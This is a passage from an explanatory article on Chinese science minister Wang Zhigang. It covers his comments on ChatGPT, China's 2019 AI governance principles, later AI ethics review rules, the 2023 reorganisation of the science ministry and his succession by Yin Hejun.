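News reports made these sentences sound more definite, in opposite directions. Chen, in *For the Chinese government, ChatGPT may be an advance*, presents "how to strengthen ethical regulation" as one of the government's major concerns, but in Pekingnology's translation Wang was restating the journalist's question when he mentioned this. Dawn (2023), a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Wang did not want ethical rules to limit such technologies too much, because that would hold back their development. This is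 a paraphrase, and the translation contains no such remark. It may be a fair summary of his attitude, since he had always wanted to develop AI and regulate it at the same time, but it is not safe to quote as his words.

The binding rules for chatbots came mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which issued them in July 2023 with six other bodies, including Wang's ministry. They were milder than the regulator's April draft. The change fits the view that Dawn attributed to Wang, but there is no sign that he caused it.

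Wang discussed ChatGPT on 5 March 2023, when he took questions in the "ministers' corridor" at the NPC for the fifth time. He said that researchers had worked for many years on the technology behind it, the processing and understanding of ordinary language, and that OpenAI had made it work well and in real time. He compared this to engines, which everyone can make but which differ in quality, and to football, where all players dribble and shoot. Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023) quotes him as saying that it is "not easy to be as good as Messi".

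He also admitted that China was behind, though translations differ on how strongly he put it. CCTV+'s *China-Minister Interviews/Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes him as saying that it "may still take some time to reach the level of OpenAI". The Global Times wrote that there was still a lot of work to do. Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023) uses the idiom 拭目以待 (roughly, "we shall have to wait and see"). This is less of a promise than the English versions because it leaves open whether China would catch up at all.

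The remark was still frank for a minister while self-reliance was national policy. He was less frank that May at the World Intelligence Congress, where he said that China held a leading position in natural language processing as of 2022, according to Ma's *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Messi comparison, unless he was counting patents or papers rather than products.

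The only specific danger from AI that Wang named in these reported remarks, from March 2019 to May 2023, was the threat to privacy. Otherwise he spoke of ethics, the law, "double-edged swords" and avoiding harm. The reports don't show him discussing a loss of human control over AI or a catastrophe. The committee went further in its sentence on future AI and its later demand that AI always remain under human control.

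The ministry joined a more direct discussion of catastrophe only after Wang left office. Wu Zhaohui, one of its vice ministers, led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 (CSIS, *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, 2023). China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

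### Was China first?

In the same March 2023 interview, Wang said China was the first country to propose principles for governing AI, according to *Minister calls for ethical AI development* (Zhang, 2023). The next day's version, *Minister calls on scientists for responsible use of AI* (Zhang, 2023), says only that China proposed eight principles in 2019. Science and Technology Daily uses the phrase 首先提出, which usually means "was the first to propose" but could also mean "proposed, to begin with", introducing the first item in a list of what China had done.

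If Wang meant the first, he was wrong. Several governments and international bodies had published comparable texts that spring.

| Date in 2019 | Text |
|---|---|
| 29 March | Japan's social principles for human-centred AI |
| 8 April | Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, from the European Commission's expert group |
| 22 May | The OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries adopted |
| 9 June | The G20's AI principles, drawn from the OECD's |
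| 17 June | China's Governance Principles |

The minutes of a Japanese ministers' meeting that day list the Japanese text on the agenda. Wang had reason to know of the European text, since Xinhua mentioned it in its report on the Tianjin conference where he spoke. China, a G20 member, had joined in the group's principles eight days before publishing its own. The committee's principles also followed the Beijing AI Principles, which a research institute backed by the ministry had released that May.

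The texts overlap heavily, and all of them include fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The sentence on more advanced AI in the Chinese principles would have been a better argument for them, because it has no counterpart among the OECD's five principles.

### From principles to binding reviews

In September 2023, a month before Wang left office, the ministry and nine other bodies issued trial rules that made the science-ethics guidelines partly enforceable. From December, organisations doing ethically sensitive work in the life sciences, medicine or AI had to have a review committee, and authorities could punish those that started such work without approval. Some projects also needed a second review by outside experts. These included highly autonomous decision systems for situations that put safety or health at risk, and algorithms that could mobilise public opinion.

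Rules specific to AI followed in April 2026. By then the science ministry had lost some of its functions, and the industry ministry led the work. Xinmin Evening News's *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025) quotes two articles of the rules as they stood in October 2025. Under Article 9, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that work on AI are each responsible for managing the ethics of that work. Their committees should include experts in the technology, its uses, ethics and law, and should monitor projects after approving them.

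Under Article 15, reviewers check an AI system for fairness, controllability, transparency and traceability, and check the qualifications of the staff. Developers must keep logs of their data, algorithms, models and systems so that investigators can trace a fault to a particular step and person. In 2019 the committee had wanted AI systems to become traceable "gradually". The duty to set up a committee was looser. Article 9 applied it only to organisations with the means, so a small company could argue that it had none.

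## The 2023 reorganisation, his replacement and his later role

Wang became minister in March 2018, when a reorganisation enlarged the science ministry. In 2023 China's leaders reorganised the ministry again, making it smaller and giving its responsibility for high-tech industry to the industry ministry. This is partly why the industry ministry led the work on the 2026 AI ethics rules.

### What the ministry gained in 2018

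The NPC approved the first reorganisation on 17 March 2018, two days before it approved Wang as minister. The reorganisation made the State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs part of MOST and put the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which had reported directly to the State Council, under the ministry's management.

The foundation mattered more to Wang's plans because it mostly pays for projects that scientists propose themselves, which is how a lot of basic research starts. Asia Society's *Technology* (2023), a guide to the institutions and people behind Chinese technology policy, puts the foundation's grants at over $5 billion a year. That is at least 35 billion yuan, equivalent to about 16% of what China spent on basic research in 2023. Wan Gang had run the ministry without control of this money.

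The foreign experts agency recruits specialists from abroad, including overseas Chinese, to work in Chinese institutions. Its best-known scheme was the Thousand Talents Program, which Asia Society notes has faced allegations of helping to transfer Western technology illegally. Wang therefore took charge of one of the most contentious parts of China's scientific relations with the United States as those relations were getting worse.

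### The March 2023 reform

The second reorganisation moved four kinds of work out of MOST.

| Work that left the ministry | Where it went |
|---|---|
| High-tech industry, science parks, technology markets and related services | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Rural science and technology | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| Science for social development, such as health and the environment | National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the environment ministry and the health commission |
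| Recruiting foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |

The last of these moves undid half of the 2018 reform, since the human resources ministry had overseen the foreign experts agency before MOST took it over. MOST kept the National Natural Science Foundation, which it had gained in the other half of that reform. It also kept responsibility for basic research, major national projects, national laboratories, technology transfer, international cooperation and reform of the research system. It was to stop reviewing and running individual research projects and instead supervise the specialised agencies that did so.

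The ministry Wang left was much narrower than the one he had taken over, but the parts it lost were mostly about applying science. It kept nearly everything it needed to pursue his goal of more basic research.

The reform's bigger change was the creation of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body above the ministry. The commission decides which strategic missions and major research projects the state will take on. It also coordinates the national laboratories and the sharing of technology between civilian and military users. According to Asia Society, Beijing had not published the names of the commission's leader or members by December 2023.

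The commission absorbed four older leading groups. One of them, on reforming the science system, was very probably the group whose office Wang had headed. The commission also took charge of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, an expert group the leadership had set up in 2019–2020. These changes moved final decisions on both reform and ethics further from the minister.

### Official reasons and outside readings

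Xiao Jie, the State Council's secretary-general, explained the government's side of the reform to the NPC on 7 March 2023. He said China faced severe technological competition and foreign attempts to contain it, so it had to organise its researchers better to master key technologies and become self-reliant sooner. The Party's own plan added the political aim of improving the Party's "centralised and unified leadership" of science, according to the South China Morning Post's *China names new science ministry chief to help lead hi-tech self-reliance drive*. The newspaper also noted that the work taken from MOST had gone to ministries with more expertise in it, leaving MOST free to concentrate on overall design and coordination.

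Asia Society interprets the reform as a shift of power from the State Council to the Party apparatus under Xi. This fits the official account quite well, since the Party openly said it wanted more control, although that account doesn't mention who had to give up some control.

It is less clear whether MOST itself became weaker. Asia Society thinks the ministry gained influence, because it hosts the commission's general office and the minister might also head that office. But the office, like the one Wang had run for the earlier leading group, works for people who outrank the minister and can overrule him. The reform probably left the ministry with less authority of its own but better access to decision-makers.

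The division of work also has a drawback, because a ministry that plans research but no longer handles high-tech industry has to persuade another ministry whenever it wants a discovery turned into a product.

### The handover

On 12 March 2023, two days after approving the government's part of the reform, the NPC kept Wang on as minister, a post he held for another seven months. DW's *China* (2023) took his reappointment, along with that of the industry minister, as a sign of continuity in technology policy.

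| From | Minister | Party secretary |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2018 | Wang Zhigang | Wang Zhigang |
| 12 March 2023 | Wang Zhigang (kept on) | Wang Zhigang |
| 7 October 2023 | Wang Zhigang | Yin Hejun |
| 24 October 2023 | Yin Hejun | Yin Hejun |

The two posts changed hands separately because the Party can replace its secretary at any time, while a new minister's appointment has to wait for a session of the NPC's Standing Committee, which usually meets about every two months. The next session ended on 24 October. After the first change, the South China Morning Post had pointed out that one person usually holds both posts, so the second change was easy to predict.

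For those 17 days Wang was in much the same position as Wan before 2018.

### Why Wang left

China Daily's *Yin Hejun appointed as minister of science and technology* reports the Standing Committee's decision but gives no reason for Wang's removal. At the same session, the committee dismissed Li Shangfu as defence minister and state councillor. It also removed Qin Gang as state councillor, after he had lost his post as foreign minister in July. RTHK's *Li Shangfu removed as Defence Minister* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, mentions Yin's appointment alongside these dismissals but does not link them to Wang.

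Wang's removal on the same day as Li and Qin is weak evidence that he was in trouble, because the Standing Committee handles many personnel changes at once. At the same session it appointed Lan Foan as finance minister to replace Liu Kun, who was 66. Ministers normally retire at about 65. Wang turned 66 that month, and his replacement, Yin, was 60.

Wang had belonged to the Party's 18th and 19th Central Committees, but he seems to have lost his seat when the Party elected the 20th in October 2022. Yin, previously an alternate member, became a full one. Most ministers who belong to the Party sit on the committee, so this was another sign that Wang was near the end of his career when the NPC kept him on.

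Age doesn't explain why he left in October rather than March, when he was already 65. The leadership may have wanted someone who knew the ministry to begin taking it apart, or it may not have settled on a successor. Yi Gang, the 65-year-old central bank governor, also got a short extension. DW called the March decision to keep him a surprise because people had expected him to retire, and he had left by the end of July.

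Retirement is by far the most likely explanation. The Party expelled Li in June 2024 for taking bribes, but Wang was still meeting the press as a former minister in 2026, which disgraced officials are not invited to do.

### Yin Hejun

Yin (born January 1963) is from the northern Chinese province of Shanxi. Like Wang, he is an electronics specialist who studied at what is now Xidian University, where he earned a master's degree in radiophysics in 1989. He then earned a doctorate in electromagnetic fields and microwave technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main network of research institutes. Asia Society dates the doctorate to 1995. The South China Morning Post gives 2005, which must be a mistake, because it also says he worked at the academy's electronics institute for almost a decade after graduating and became a vice-president of the academy in 2008.

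He directed that institute from 2001 to 2006. He was also a deputy commander of the Shenzhou 7 crewed spaceflight in 2008 and of the lunar programme when the Chang'e 3 probe landed on the Moon in 2013. From 2015 to 2017 he was a vice minister at MOST, responsible for high-tech development and international cooperation. Wang headed the ministry's Party group at the time, so the two men had worked together.

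Yin then became a deputy mayor of Beijing and, in 2018, deputy party secretary of Tianjin, before returning to the academy in 2020. Asia Society suggests that his ties to senior politicians in the two cities may have helped him become a minister. His experience also suited the post unusually well, since he had worked in research, in the ministry and in local government, while Wang had come to MOST from a state company.

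### What changed under Yin

Self-reliance is still the main goal. Li (2026) reports in *China to accelerate push for tech self-reliance in new five-year plan* that Yin promised in March 2026 to speed it up. That October he told the ministry's Party group to make full use of the "whole-of-nation system", as Liu reported in Science and Technology Daily. Wang had promoted the same system in 2021.

Who should pay for basic research also remains unresolved. In September 2026 Yin called for more money from central and local budgets and stronger policies to draw in companies, according to the technology news site TMTPost. Wang had asked for nearly the same things in 2019. Yin also wanted to make it easier for private donors to set up science foundations or give money to basic research.

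The clearest change is that Yin wants the state to plan research and industry together, instead of waiting for a result and then looking for a use for it. Zhang Guangjun, one of his vice ministers, likewise said at a press conference on 29 September 2026 that policy would direct research to where there was demand, according to Xinhua. This could get useful technology into factories sooner, but it could also displace the basic research that Wang most wanted to protect.

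Yin (2026) argues in *Leading the Development of Future Industries Through High-Level Self-Reliance*, an article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, that the boundaries between basic research, applied research and technology development are "increasingly blurred". He still wants more "0 to 1" breakthroughs, the phrase Wang's ministry had used for its programme of original research. If he is right about the boundaries, the share of spending that goes to basic research, which Wang tried to raise to 8%, will become harder to measure and easier to inflate.

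AI has a much larger place in Yin's plans. In the *Qiushi* article he says it is moving from specialised towards general intelligence, describes AI agents as an important new direction, and expects AI to change how scientists work. At the September press conference he called for researchers to adopt it faster. He also sounds more confident about China's own models than Wang did when he compared OpenAI to Messi. In an interview that the People's Daily published in July 2026, Yin described the Chinese large models DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM as internationally leading. That is a fair description of where they stand among models that anyone can download, but less so in AI as a whole.

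He sounds a lot like his predecessor on the risks of AI. At a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in the United States from 31 August to 1 September 2026, he said that new technologies such as AI brought both opportunities and challenges and that countries had to deal with them together. 东方财富网's *科技部部长阴和俊率团赴美国出席2026年二十国集团创新部长级会议* (2026) reports that he also called for AI to be people-centred and for help in closing the digital divide. The brief account of his speech has nothing about losing control of AI systems.

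### Wang since leaving office

Wang is now a member of the 14th National Committee of the CPPCC, the advisory body in which Wan had been a vice chairman. On 7 March 2026 he took reporters' questions in the "Members' Corridor", the CPPCC's version of the ministers' corridor, where he had taken questions as a minister. Yin had spoken in the ministers' corridor two days earlier.

The two men's messages were almost the same. Wang said that self-reliance would "remain a top priority" in China's modernisation from 2026 to 2030, according to CGTN. He praised progress in quantum technology, AI assistants that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, and embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots or other machines). He also called for more openness and international cooperation, as he had throughout his time as minister.

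His most interesting remark, quoted in CCTV+'s *China sees fruitful sci-tech innovation achievements in 2021-2025* (2026), was that technology companies had become "a powerful new force in basic research". In 2019 he had complained that private companies rarely took part in such research. If the change is as large as he suggested, it is one of the better results of the policies he began. But he gave no figures in the reported remarks, and he had been in charge for most of the period he was describing.

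On 19 May 2026 the CPPCC held a session on developing education, science and talent together, according to Xinhua's *CPPCC members discuss boost for education, technology and talent building* (2026). Two days later the People's Daily published a contribution on the subject by a Wang Zhigang, deputy head of the CPPCC's education, science, health and sports committee. He is very probably the former minister, since the committee covers his old field and its head in 2023 was a former education minister. The contribution's title is a call for better "top-level design", the usual Chinese term for planning from the centre.
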